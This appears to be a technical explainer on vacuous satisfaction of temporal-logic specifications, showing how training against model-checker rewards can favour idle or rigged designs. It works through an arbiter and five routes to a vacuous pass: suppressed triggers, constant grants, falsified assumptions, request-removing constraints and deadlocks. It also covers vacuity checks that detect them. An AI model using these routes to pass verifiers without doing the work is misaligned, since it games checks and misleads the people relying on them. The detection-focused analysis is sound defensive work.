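# Vacuous satisfaction of temporal-logic specifications as a loophole in verifier-based rewards

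## What is vacuous satisfaction, and why does it matter when a verifier gives the reward?

Vacuous satisfaction occurs when a system meets a formal specification only because part of that specification is never triggered. The usual example is the rule G(req → F grant), which means "always, if a request comes, a grant eventually follows". Only a request without a later grant can break this rule, so a system in which no request ever occurs satisfies it, even if the system has no working way to grant anything. A model checker, which is a program that decides whether every execution of a finite model satisfies a specification, reports success on such a system. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) uses the same example, in a variant of the logic that covers branching futures, and calls this result a vacuous pass.

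Researchers in hardware and software verification have written about vacuous passes since the mid-1990s, mostly as signs of an engineer's mistake. Several groups now use the output of model checkers and related tools to train the programs that produce the designs, including language models. These programs get the same reward for a vacuous pass as for a real one.

### Executions and temporal operators

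An execution is the sequence of states that a system runs through. Each state carries a set of basic statements that are true in it, such as req or grant. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these statements with the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds four operators for time:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
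- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

In G(req → F grant), req is the trigger, the "if" part of the rule. G applies the rule at every step of the execution, and F grant means that a grant must eventually occur, with no time limit.

Standard LTL describes infinite executions, but training episodes end, so *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning against temporal-logic specifications, uses a version for finite executions. In this version, X p is false for every p at the last step, since there is no next step, and a request at that step breaks the rule unless the grant comes in the same step. A late request can therefore only hurt the learner. An execution without any request satisfies the rule in both versions.

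### Controllers, environment models and counterexamples

The systems of interest here consist of a controller, which reads inputs from its surroundings and chooses outputs, and an environment model, which describes what those surroundings can do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) uses both in training a language model to write driving instructions. Its environment model is a set of states with permitted transitions between them. For a traffic light, the statements red, yellow and green, each true or false, give eight conceivable combinations, and the model keeps the three that a working light can show. The controller is a second small state machine, whose transitions depend on what it observes and whose outputs are actions. The two run together as a product, in which every state pairs an environment state with a controller state.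 The model checker NuSMV tests each specification on that product from all possible initial states.

The controller can affect whether a trigger ever occurs in the product. Suppose that clients may send a request only while the controller shows a "ready" signal. A controller that never shows the signal removes all requests from the product, even though the environment model is accurate and the formula is exactly what the engineer meant. If clients can send requests at any time, some executions contain requests whatever the controller does, and the check fails unless grants follow.

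When a check fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, an execution that violates the specification. Yang and colleagues get theirs as a list of states and the actions taken in them. One such execution is enough to refute a claim about all executions, so it also explains the failure. No single execution can prove that a specification is satisfied, because the specification has to hold for all of them. The search itself doesn't help much either. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out that a model checker may visit every state of a system, whether or not that state affects the result. Most tools therefore return only "satisfied". To learn more, an engineer has to run a vacuity check, which tests whether the specification would still hold with one of its parts replaced by something stricter, or look for an interesting witness, which in this example is an execution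 that contains a request and its grant.

This asymmetry also affects automated repair. In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) built controllers from a language model's step-by-step instructions and used counterexamples to refine their queries to the model. A vacuous pass produces no counterexample, so a loop of this kind makes no further refinement and accepts the idle controller as finished.

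### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy makes many attempts at a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then changes the policy to make high-reward attempts more likely. This requires a way to score attempts, but doesn't require anyone to supply a correct solution. When the score comes from a formal tool, it is called a verifier-based reward, and there are several ways to compute one.

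The simplest reward is pass or fail. Bacchiani's "sparse acceptance" reward, for example, gives a positive amount at the end of an episode exactly when the execution satisfies the formula. But an agent that has just started training fails nearly every time. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to write programs along with machine-checked proofs, points out that a proof one step short of completion then gets the same score as a program that does not compile. The paper uses a graded reward instead. The verifier breaks each program's correctness into separate proof obligations, and the score is the weighted fraction of these that are proved, plus a bonus of 2 for a complete proof. On held-out code-generation problems from the DafnyBench collection, models trained with this reward reached 93.5% verified programs,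 against 71.0% with a pass/fail reward under otherwise identical settings. These are ordinary programs with conditions on entry and exit, not controllers with temporal rules, but the question of what to reward is the same.

When a verifier checks many specifications instead of one, the natural score is the number satisfied. Yang and colleagues' driving study uses this number to rank responses. They sample several responses to the same prompt, turn each into a controller, and check it against every specification. For each pair of responses, they mark the one that satisfies more specifications as better. Ten responses to one prompt give up to 45 pairs.

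The pairs then serve as training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* for human judgements of text. DPO trains a language model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The older approach fits a separate reward model to the judgements and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO aims at the same optimum without either step. In the driving study, the share of satisfied specifications rose from 60% to above 90%, but any vacuous passes count as much as other passes in that figure.

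Counting satisfied rules can even rank an idle controller above a useful one. If one controller serves every request but breaks a timing rule, and another does nothing and breaks no rules, the idle one has the higher count. It therefore becomes the preferred response, and training moves the model towards it.

### Equal scores and what breaks the tie

The main problem is that a reward that depends only on the verdict gives a vacuous solution and a useful one the same score. For example, every execution that satisfies the stricter formula G ¬req, "no request ever occurs", also satisfies G(req → F grant). A policy that prevents all requests therefore meets the original rule with probability 1, and no policy can do better. Bacchiani proves more generally that if one formula implies another, any policy that satisfies the stronger one with certainty is optimal for both. Bacchiani uses the theorem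 to warn against a popular experiment in which researchers weaken a clause, retrain and compare the results, but it also applies to the idle controller.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same situation from the side of the learning algorithm. Every model that produces only valid outputs has an expected reward of exactly 1, whether it repeats one output forever or varies across all of them. Plain policy-gradient training, the basic method of following the slope of expected reward, therefore has no mechanism for selecting among these models.

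Would finer-grained rewards help? Probably not by themselves. One common refinement pays the learner along the way for getting closer to satisfaction. Bacchiani shows that for one standard form of this, in which the payments are differences of a "potential" between successive steps, the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is

expected return = c + k · P(satisfied),

with k positive and c the same for every policy, so the best policies are the same as before. Bacchiani does not extend the claim to other kinds of shaping. The graded reward of Ma and colleagues has a similar limit in their code-generation task. It separates failed attempts from one another very well, but two fully verified programs that leave the specification intact both score 1 for their obligations and 2 for the bonus. Partial credit makes it easier to reach a pass. It is silent on which pass.

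Since the verdict doesn't separate the idle controller from a useful one, which of them a policy learns probably depends on which is easier to find. A policy can only learn from solutions it produces. The idle controller has to get only one thing right, while a useful one must respond correctly to every order in which inputs can arrive. Early in training, when most attempts fail, the idle design may well be the only one in a batch that passes.

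An early lead of this sort tends to grow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that picks whole outcomes and follows the exact slope of expected reward. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, they find

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a, the advantage, is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Equal rewards mean equal advantages, and the right-hand side becomes (pᵢ − pⱼ)a. Whichever outcome is already more likely pulls further ahead. If a model writes the idle controller in 2% of attempts and a useful one in 0.1%, the idle controller gets twenty times the weight in the update, for the same reward. The push weakens as failures become rare, because the average approaches the reward for a pass and the advantage shrinks towards zero.

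Language-model training usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the measure of drift and a coefficient β for its strength. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out where such training ends up if it succeeds perfectly. For two outputs y₁ and y₂ with rewards R(y₁) and R(y₂),

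log [π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β,

where π₀ is the starting model and π\* the optimal trained one. With equal rewards the last term vanishes. The odds between the two outputs stay what they were at the start, for any value of β, so twenty to one remains twenty to one. DPO aims at an optimum of the same form, and the same holds there for two outputs to which it assigns equal implicit reward.

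The two analyses are not fully consistent. Sinha and colleagues claim that their equation also holds under a KL penalty, which looks too strong because the penalty adds its own term to the slope. But neither analysis includes anything that would make a rarer, useful design as likely as an equally rewarded idle one. The same mathematics implies that if a model mostly writes useful controllers to begin with, training would not push it to stop.

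The tie is easily broken, however, because real rewards often have other terms. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at the optimum. A small penalty for energy use, program length or each action taken would favour a controller that does nothing, and with β this small it would decide the outcome. A small bonus for useful behaviour could reverse the result just as easily. A reward difference of β · log 20, or about 0.003, would cancel a starting advantage of twenty to one. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the bonus tracks useful behaviour. In practice, a model that never produces a useful controller during training never receives the bonus.

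### A mistake and a selected solution

The classic literature instead attributes vacuous passes to mistakes. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives possible errors in modelling the system or the specification as the reason to suspect a successful check. For example, an engineer forgets to connect the request line or misspells a signal name, and the rule passes because nothing can trigger it. The vacuous pass is an accident in one design, and someone who knows what the design was for sees a warning and repairs it.

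Optimisation can produce vacuous passes even when the formula and the environment model are both correct. Training selects among thousands of candidates by score alone, and nobody reads the individual reports. It can therefore favour vacuous designs even if they are rare, provided they are easier to reach than useful ones. Correcting a misnamed signal permanently removes an accidental vacuous pass, but if one easy vacuous pass is blocked during training, the procedure will go on to reward the next easiest. This can happen without the model intending to cheat or understanding what the rule was for.

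### What the generator may write

A vacuous pass can arise in different ways, depending on how much of the verification problem the trained model produces. The relevant parts are the controller, the environment model, the assumptions (conditions on the environment under which the controller must do its job) and the specification.

| Component under the generator's control | How the request rule can pass with no grant |
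|---|---|
| Controller | It never shows the signal that clients need before they can send a request |
| Environment model | It leaves out every transition on which a request arrives |
| Assumptions | They include a condition that no execution meets, so the guarantee never applies |
| Specification | It contains a rule that nothing can break, such as G(req → F true) |

In the narrowest case, the language model writes only the controller. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026), the prompt contains the complete problem, including the inputs, the outputs, the assumptions, and the guarantees that the controller must achieve when the assumptions hold. The language model must return a finite-state machine in the input format of nuXmv, another model checker. This task is reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a temporal-logic specification, and dedicated tools do it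 without any training. The driving study divides the work the same way. Human experts or operating manuals supply the environment model, task designers or rule books supply the specifications, and the language model writes only the steps that become the controller. A language model in this position can still suppress a trigger that depends on the controller's outputs, but it cannot change the specifications.

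Ma and colleagues have more loopholes to close, because their model submits a program file that contains both the specification and the code. The model could weaken a postcondition (what must hold when the program exits), strengthen a precondition (what must hold when it starts) to exclude the hard inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. To keep the specification fixed, an audit extracts it from every submission and compares it with the original. A program that verifies only after the specification is changed scores between −1 and 0, below any partial attempt that leaves the specification intact. A program that assumes what it had to prove scores at most −2.

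That kind of audit needs an original to compare against. *LASA* (2025) concerns security checks for computer chips in which a language model helps write the properties, so an original may not exist. If the model proposes G(p → F q) for a chip where p never occurs, the property passes, and neither the chip's designer nor the model has made a change that a comparison could detect.

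## How can a generated design pass a model checker without doing its job?

A small arbiter is enough to work through the different ways. An arbiter is a circuit that controls access to a shared resource. This one has a single input, req, which a client switches on to ask for access, and two outputs. The output ready is on while the arbiter accepts requests, and grant gives the client access. The rule is

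G((req ∧ ready) → X grant),

or "whenever a request arrives while ready is on, a grant follows at the next step". In the input language of NuSMV, an arbiter that does this properly takes only a few lines:

```
VAR
  req : boolean;  ready : boolean;  grant : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(ready) := TRUE;
  next(ready) := !(req & ready);
  init(grant) := FALSE;
  next(grant) := req & ready;
LTLSPEC G ((req & ready) -> X grant)
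```

The arbiter starts ready. After accepting a request, it grants access for one step, with ready off, and then accepts requests again. The model never assigns a value to req, so req can take either value at any step. *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, has a similar variable in its first example and calls it an unconstrained input. NuSMV checks every sequence of requests, finds no violation, and prints the formula followed by "is true".

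Five kinds of useless design also pass the model checker. In the table, M is the model that the tool checks, which combines the controller and its environment, and M ⊨ φ means that every execution of M satisfies φ. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p holds at every step from some point on. A deadlock is a state with no successor. A fair execution is an infinite execution that meets any conditions the model places on what must keep happening.

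| Route | Formal condition | What NuSMV prints | What the generator must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The arbiter never raises ready | M ⊨ G ¬(req ∧ ready) | "is true" | Controller |
| 2. The arbiter always grants | M ⊨ G X grant | "is true" | Controller |
| 3. The specification is GF(req ∧ ready) → GF grant, and the arbiter keeps ready low | M ⊨ FG ¬(req ∧ ready) | "is true" | Controller |
| 4. An added constraint C rules out requests or contradicts another constraint | M with C ⊨ G ¬req, although M alone does not | "is true", in some cases with a warning about initial states | Environment model or assumptions |
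| 5. The model deadlocks or has no fair execution | M ⊨ G false, if no fair execution is left | "is true", with a warning only in verbose mode | Usually the environment model or assumptions |

### Route 1: the trigger never occurs

If the generator replaces the four assignments with ready := FALSE and grant := FALSE, requests can still arrive at any moment, but req and ready are never both true in a reachable state, so the design can't break the rule. The pass is vacuous because the design would satisfy the rule with any consequence in place of grant. With false, for example, the rule becomes G((req ∧ ready) → X false). Since X false never holds on an infinite execution, this is equivalent to G ¬(req ∧ ready), which the design satisfies.

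The defect can be harder to spot than a signal stuck at zero. If the arbiter reads `req` before it sets `ready` in the same step, the generator can write `ready := !req`. A simulation then shows `ready` switching on and off, but the two signals are never on together, so the trigger is still unreachable. An arbiter that has to set `ready` before it reads `req` can't do this. Any step with `ready` on could contain a request, so the arbiter can avoid the trigger only by keeping `ready` off all the time.

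Hardware engineers usually see vacuous passes when the circuit works but the property is wrong. Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* traces vacuous proofs mostly to a poorly written property whose left-hand side describes a state that can never occur. Language models often make such mistakes. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) examined SANGAM and AssertionForge, two published systems that use language models to write formal properties for a circuit from its written description. On two circuits, between 22% and 33% of the generated properties were vacuous. (The paper prints the highest figure as 35.88%, but its count of 75 out of 224 gives 33%.) Mali and Karfa attribute this to signal names that do not exist in the circuit, so the condition on the left-hand side may never become true.

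Neither system trains its language model on the verdicts, so these figures measure ordinary error. SANGAM does use the formal tool's logs to revise its properties. Its vacuous share was larger than AssertionForge's on one circuit (29% against 23%) and smaller on the other (22% against 33%), so there is no clear sign that such feedback makes vacuous passes more or less common. But the figures do suggest that a model that writes the properties will regularly produce vacuous passes even before it is trained on the verdicts.

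### Route 2: the trigger makes no difference

With grant := TRUE, the arbiter grants access at every step. Requests now arrive while the ready signal is on and are granted one step later, but they have no effect on the result. The design also satisfies G X grant, which is the original rule with its trigger replaced by true.

Whether this design fails to do its job depends on facts that the rule leaves out. With a single client and no cost to granting, a permanent grant may be perfectly acceptable. If the resource is a motor that should run only on demand, or if several clients share it, a permanent grant is useless or dangerous. An engineer would probably respond by forbidding grants that nobody asked for:

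G(¬(req ∧ ready) → X ¬grant).

The additional rule excludes the permanent grant, because some executions contain steps without a request. But an arbiter that never raises ready and never grants still satisfies both rules. A reward that counts satisfied rules now gives this arbiter two points instead of one.

Looking for an execution in which a request is followed by its grant also fails to expose a design that always grants, since nearly every execution of that design with a request contains such a grant. The design's grants don't depend on requests, and a single execution containing both is no evidence that they do.

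### Route 3: the arbiter falsifies the assumption

Many specifications have the form "if the environment behaves, the controller delivers". For the arbiter, one such specification is

GF(req ∧ ready) → GF grant,

Suppose an arbiter must satisfy the specification "if the arbiter accepts requests infinitely often, it grants access infinitely often". The first half is meant to be a condition on the client, but it depends on the `ready` signal, which the arbiter sets. An arbiter that always keeps `ready` low makes the condition false on every execution, so the specification holds even if the arbiter never grants access.

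This specification is easier to cheat than the step-by-step rule, under which one accepted request without a grant is a violation. The arbiter can accept a thousand requests, ignore them all, and still pass if it then keeps ready low forever. The specification is vacuously satisfied whenever FG ¬(req ∧ ready) holds, meaning that accepted requests eventually stop. No finite simulation can prove that they have stopped, because another request could always be accepted later.

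The fix here is to write GF req → GF grant. If req is an unconstrained input, some executions contain infinitely many requests whatever the arbiter does, and on those it must keep granting. Automatic synthesis tools can also return controllers that make their own assumptions false, so this problem can occur without a trained generator.

### Route 4: a constraint removes the requests

The generator can also leave the arbiter unchanged and constrain its environment. In NuSMV, the line `INVAR !req` restricts the model to states without a request, so the rule passes for any arbiter.

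The way NuSMV and its successor nuXmv combine constraints makes it easy for a design to pass without doing its job. According to the *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (2019) from FBK, the research institute in Trento behind both tools, multiple INVAR constraints are joined by "and". So are multiple INIT constraints, which restrict the starting states, and multiple TRANS constraints, which restrict the permitted steps. A new constraint can therefore remove executions but never add any. An LTL specification applies to every execution, so each specification that held before the change still holds, and some that failed may now hold. If the reward is the number of satisfied LTL specifications, a generator that may write constraints can never lower its reward by adding one.

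Banning constraints altogether would be hard because ordinary verification needs them. For example, YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* explain that SBY, the front end of the open-source hardware suite Yosys, gives reset signals no special treatment, so an engineer who wants the circuit to start from a reset has to add an assumption such as "initial assume(reset)". Without the word "initial", the assumption would hold reset on at every step. In most circuits no request would then get through, so most rules about requests would pass without being tested.

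In some current systems, a language model writes these assumptions. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) have a language model produce the properties, the assumptions and any helper logic together. They then insert faults into the circuit, and the model must revise its work if the properties catch fewer than 85% of the valid faults. An assumption that excludes all requests would hide every fault in request handling, so it would normally lower the percentage caught, but it would not show up in a plain pass-or-fail verdict.

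Constraints may also contradict each other, leaving no initial state. In a three-line example from the nuXmv manual, a variable named a never changes, an INIT line makes it true, and an INVAR line makes it false. Cavada and colleagues warn that models written with INIT and TRANS can end up with no initial state or with missing successors, and that "logical absurdities" may follow. According to NuSMV's *FAQ*, NuSMV checks formulas in CTL, a branching-time logic, over all initial states that begin some fair execution, and if there are none, "all formulas pass". Even EF grant, which claims that a grant is possible, passes in that case, so an engineer who adds such a claim to guard against vacuity is falsely reassured a second time.

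nuXmv does have a warning for an empty set of initial states, but it is unreliable as a sign of a broken model. Davidbrcz, in *nuxmv empty initial set of states for ltl formula*, a question on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, got the warning for an LTL specification and not for its CTL counterpart on the same model. A commenter added that nuXmv prints it for the formula FALSE → TRUE as well. The likely reason is that the tool checks LTL by combining the model with a machine for the negated formula. If the negation cannot hold in any initial state, the combined machine has no initial states, even though the model itself does. A training loop that rejected every design with this warning would then throw out some sound ones.

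Yosys has a more direct test for contradictory assumptions. Its bounded model checker, smtbmc, searches for property violations up to a given number of steps. With the option --presat, it first checks whether any execution satisfies the assumptions, ignoring the properties. If none does, it prints "Assumptions are unsatisfiable!" and returns the status PREUNSAT, as the YosysHQ source code shows. Two other options list the assumptions involved and reduce the list to a minimal conflicting set. However, an assumption that req is always off is not contradictory. The check finds an execution without requests and smtbmc continues to the proof, so --presat does not detect assumptions that only remove requests.

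### Route 5: no execution survives

If a model has no infinite execution, every LTL specification is true of it, even G false. The NuSMV FAQ gives the example of a 16-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step, with a constraint that keeps it below 100. At 99, the counter has no permitted next value, so every execution stops there. NuSMV reports that G(c = 0), "the counter is always 0", is true, although the counter is 1 after the first step.

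The default output shows only that verdict. At verbosity level 1 (-v 1), NuSMV adds a warning that the "Fair states set of the finite state machine is empty" and that the results may not be trustworthy. A separate command, check_fsm, or the option -ctt in batch mode, tests whether every state has a successor, a property called totality. NuSMV's *Check for Transition Relation Totality* gives the formal condition that no state may violate EX true ("some next state exists"). The LTL and CTL algorithms depend on totality but do not test for it, and the FAQ leaves the check to the user. nuXmv has a setting that runs the check automatically with the other batch steps, but it is off by default.

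Constraints that are each reasonable alone can together cause a deadlock. *nuXmv debugging models* (Magnago, 2020) gives an example with two constraints. If x = 2, the next x must be 0, and if y = a, the next x must be 1. When x = 2 and y = a, no next state is possible, and `check_fsm` prints that state.

The arbiter can deadlock in the same way, with a worse result. Take an arbiter that is always ready and never grants, and let the generator copy the rule into the environment model as a constraint:

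```
TRANS (req & ready) -> next(grant)
```

The controller forbids a grant exactly where this line requires one, so a state with an accepted request has no successor. NuSMV's standard LTL algorithm ignores every execution that leads into a deadlock, which leaves only the executions without requests, where the rule holds. The arbiter therefore passes even though it never grants a request.

The warning about fair states doesn't appear here, since an execution in which no request ever comes can continue forever. Only the totality check finds the problem. NuSMV can also do bounded model checking with a SAT solver (a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true). This method also looks for finite counterexamples, and the FAQ gives a small model on which it finds a violation that the standard method misses. It wouldn't help with this arbiter, because showing that X grant is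 false requires a next step without a grant, and there is no next step after an accepted request.

A model can also have no executions left to check even without a deadlock. A JUSTICE line in NuSMV or nuXmv names a condition that must hold infinitely often, and the tool ignores executions on which it doesn't. Suppose an engineer writes the assumption from the third route as JUSTICE (req & ready) instead of putting it inside the formula. An arbiter that never raises ready then has no fair executions. The false assumption inside the formula made only one specification pass, but as a JUSTICE line it makes every LTL specification in the file pass, including those about unrelated parts of the system. A generator that writes only the controller can cause this, because the engineer's fairness condition depends on one of the controller's outputs. Every state still has a successor, so check_fsm reports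 nothing, but the verbose warning does reveal this problem.

Neither diagnostic can replace the other, and a pipeline that reads only the "is true" lines uses neither. A third option, for rules that only forbid certain states, is nuXmv's invariant check, which tests all states reachable from the initial ones and ignores fairness conditions, as the FBK manual notes. The rule "the counter is 0" should fail when written as an invariant, because a state with the counter at 1 is reachable whether or not the execution continues forever.

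These checks are harder to keep in training, where the tool may have to run thousands of times and needs to be fast. The NuSMV FAQ's first general suggestion for saving time is cone-of-influence reduction, which leaves out variables that do not affect the property being checked. With this option on, NuSMV does not build the complete model, which the totality check needs, unless the user forces it to with another command.

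### Who can stop a request from arriving?

The first and third routes work for a generator that writes only the controller because the trigger, req ∧ ready, includes an output, ready. If the rule were G(req → X grant), with req unconstrained, a controller that has a response for every input in every state could not make the trigger unreachable. It could still pass vacuously by granting all the time, but an idle controller would fail.

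Suppressing a pure input takes some other lever. The generator may write an environment model in which requests never occur, or add a constraint that excludes them. It can also use a handshake, the arrangement already mentioned in which clients ask only while ready is on:

```
INVAR req -> ready
```

With this line in the model, `ready := FALSE` again removes every request. Nothing deadlocks and no set of states is empty, so neither of NuSMV's warnings should appear. Someone deciding which triggers the controller can't suppress therefore has to trace dependencies through the environment model as well as read the formula. Declaring `req` as an input variable doesn't guarantee that the controller can't suppress it, because FBK's manual allows constraints of the form "if this input is on, that state variable is on".

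Adding the guarantee GF ready, "the arbiter is ready infinitely often", can restore some protection. If req is unconstrained and the generator writes only the controller, this guarantee rules out the first and third routes. On the execution where the client makes a request at every step, a request is accepted whenever the arbiter is ready, and the original rule then requires a grant. The trigger must therefore be reachable, and the assumption must hold on at least one execution.

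The handshake weakens even this. If the arbiter can read req before setting ready, the generator may again write ready := !req. The handshake allows a request only when ready is on, but this assignment turns ready off whenever a request comes. Both can hold only if no request ever comes, so ready stays on forever. The design then satisfies GF ready, but no client can ever use it. Requiring the arbiter to set ready before it reads req rules out this assignment.

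The generator's notation can rule out this trick. Cavada and colleagues recommend describing systems with assignments alone where possible, because NuSMV then rejects double and circular definitions and the result is implementable. If the client and the arbiter are both written as assignments, req and ready depend on each other within the same step, so NuSMV rejects the model. The circularity rule doesn't apply to a handshake written as an INVAR line.

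The same choice determines how much a "controller only" task really restricts a language model. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* requires models to answer in the nuXmv input language, which also contains INVAR, TRANS and JUSTICE. If a pipeline accepted these lines from a model nominally limited to the controller, the model could also remove inputs, create deadlocks or discard inconvenient executions. Accepting only assignments to the declared outputs would prevent this, but it would still allow `ready := FALSE`, which is an ordinary assignment to an output.

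## How do model checkers detect a vacuous pass and produce a witness?

After a specification passes, a vacuity check changes one part of the formula and runs the model checker again. If the formula would pass with anything in that part's place, the original part did not affect the result.

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, turned this idea into a definition in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). Take a specification φ, a part ψ of it (a subformula) and a model M, and write φ[ψ ← χ] for φ with χ in place of ψ. The subformula ψ is irrelevant in M if

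M ⊨ φ[ψ ← χ] for every formula χ,

and φ passes vacuously if M satisfies φ and at least one subformula is irrelevant. In the arbiter that never raises ready, X grant is irrelevant in this sense.

Purandare and Somenzi explain in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002) that the IBM method handled a fragment of a branching-time logic in which at most one side of each two-sided operator counts as "interesting", and that it replaced only the smallest interesting subformula. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended the check to all subformulas and to CTL\*, a much larger logic that includes LTL.

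### Polarity and substitution

A tool cannot try every replacement formula χ, because there are infinitely many. Kupferman and Vardi showed that for a single occurrence of a subformula, trying only the strictest replacement is enough.

The strictest replacement depends on polarity. An occurrence is positive if it lies under an even number of negations and negative if it lies under an odd number. The formula A → B is short for ¬A ∨ B, so the trigger A is negative and the consequence B is positive. The operators X, F, G and U add no negations.

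Making a positive part harder to satisfy can only make the whole formula harder to satisfy, and false is the hardest formula to satisfy. If M satisfies φ[ψ ← false], then M also satisfies φ[ψ ← χ] for every χ, so ψ is irrelevant. If M does not satisfy φ[ψ ← false], then ψ is relevant, because false is one of the replacements. For a negative part, the direction reverses and the strictest replacement is true. For example, replacing a rule's trigger with true makes the rule apply at every step.

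The arbiter's rule gives four tests of this kind:

- Replacing X grant by false gives G ¬(req ∧ ready).
- Replacing the whole trigger by true gives G X grant.
- Replacing only req by true gives G(ready → X grant).
- Replacing only ready by true gives G(req → X grant).

All four are ordinary LTL formulas, so NuSMV or any other LTL model checker can test them without modification.

The opposite constant helps diagnose a specification that fails. Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (2004), call a failure vacuous if the formula still fails when a subformula is given its most lenient replacement. Suppose an engineer requires both the arbiter's rule and GF ready, and the arbiter never raises ready. The combined formula still fails when grant is replaced by true, so the engineer doesn't need to look for the fault in the grants.

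### Running the test on the arbiter

On the working arbiter, which grants access one step after it accepts a request, the two most useful tests take two more lines in the input file:

```
LTLSPEC G !(req & ready)
LTLSPEC G X grant
```

Both should fail. For the first, NuSMV has to return an execution in which a request arrives while ready is on, such as this one:

| Step | req | ready | grant |
|---|---|---|---|
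| 0 | on | on | off |
| 1 | off | off | on |
| 2 and all later steps | off | on | off |

This counterexample to the stricter formula is also an interesting witness for the original rule. Because it is an execution of a model that has already passed the original rule, a grant must follow the request. The same execution would break the rule if false replaced X grant, so whether it satisfies the rule depends on the consequence.

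The argument works for any single occurrence of a subformula ψ, provided that φ has already passed. A counterexample to the stricter formula φ[ψ ← false] (or φ[ψ ← true] for a negative occurrence) then still satisfies φ. If the arbiter sometimes ignored a request, the counterexample to G ¬(req ∧ ready) could be a run in which it did so, and an engineer could mistake that bug for a witness.

The second line, G X grant, fails because the client may never send a request, and then no grant comes. The other two tests also fail. Ready can be on without a request, and then no grant follows. A request that arrives at step 1, while ready is off, gets no grant at step 2. So every part of the rule is relevant in the working arbiter.

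### Results on the five routes

The same two tests flag all five kinds of useless design, though not always through the same formula. In the third route, the specification is GF(req ∧ ready) → GF grant, so the stricter formulas are FG ¬(req ∧ ready) and GF grant.

| Design | With the consequence replaced by false | With the trigger replaced by true |
|---|---|---|
| Working arbiter | Fails and gives a witness | Fails |
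| 1. Ready never on | Holds: vacuous | Fails |
| 2. Grant always on | Fails and gives a witness | Holds: vacuous |
| 3. The arbiter falsifies the assumption | Holds: vacuous | Fails |
| 4. A constraint removes all requests | Holds: vacuous | Fails |
| 5. A deadlock follows every accepted request | Holds in NuSMV's standard LTL check: vacuous | Fails |
| 4 or 5. No initial state or no fair execution | Holds: vacuous | Holds: vacuous |

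The original IBM method would probably have missed the permanent-grant case, because it would replace only the consequence and produce a witness that makes the pass look non-vacuous.

An engineer could add the rule G(¬(req ∧ ready) → X ¬grant) to forbid unrequested grants, but an arbiter that is never ready and never grants satisfies both rules vacuously. The first rule still holds with false in place of its consequence, and the new rule still holds with true in place of its trigger, since G X ¬grant holds.

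The model checker can detect the third route, which no finite simulation can expose. It decides whether FG ¬(req ∧ ready) holds on all infinite executions, and here it does, so the check reports a vacuous pass.

In the fourth route, the result doesn't show whether the controller or the constraint caused the vacuous pass. The engineer can find out by repeating the test without the constraint. If G ¬(req ∧ ready) now fails, the constraint had removed the requests. If it still holds, the controller or some other part of the model prevents the trigger.

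On a model with no executions, every stricter formula passes too, so the check marks each part of the specification as irrelevant. The check catches the problem only because a sound design must fail the stricter formula. A formula that a sound design should pass, such as EF (req & ready), also passes on such a model and so gives no warning. It is therefore safer to check a formula that should fail and treat the absence of a counterexample as a warning.

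Deadlocks are harder to handle. NuSMV's standard algorithm flags the arbiter that stops after every accepted request, but a bounded model checker that accepts finite counterexamples would refute G ¬(req ∧ ready) with a single state in which req and ready are both on. It would then count the pass as non-vacuous, even though that execution ends before any grant. The formal theory excludes this situation by assumption. In *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003), for instance, Armoni, Fix and colleagues define a model so that every state has a successor. A pipeline that uses a bounded tool for the vacuity check should therefore run the totality check first or require the witness to contain the grant.

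### How many parts should the check cover?

Testing only the consequence is cheap, but it can miss a lot. Purandare and Somenzi examined a floating-point multiplier that comes with the model checker VIS. One of its specifications had the form

AG(START ∧ valid(x) ∧ valid(y) → valid(z)),

where AG means "in every reachable state", x and y are the inputs, z is the output, and valid excludes very small numbers that the circuit doesn't support. For similar rules about the multiplier, the IBM method found nothing wrong, because their triggers did occur. Purandare and Somenzi then replaced each elementary statement in the formula separately. Of 24 replacements, 20 passed.

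The passes revealed two bugs and a stronger fact about the circuit. The bugs were that the environment model never assigned a value to the start input, and that the top bit of the exponent could be wrong after an overflow. The stronger fact was that the output was valid in every reachable state, whatever the inputs, so the trigger was unnecessary, as it is for the arbiter that always grants. The engineer could put this fact into the specification.

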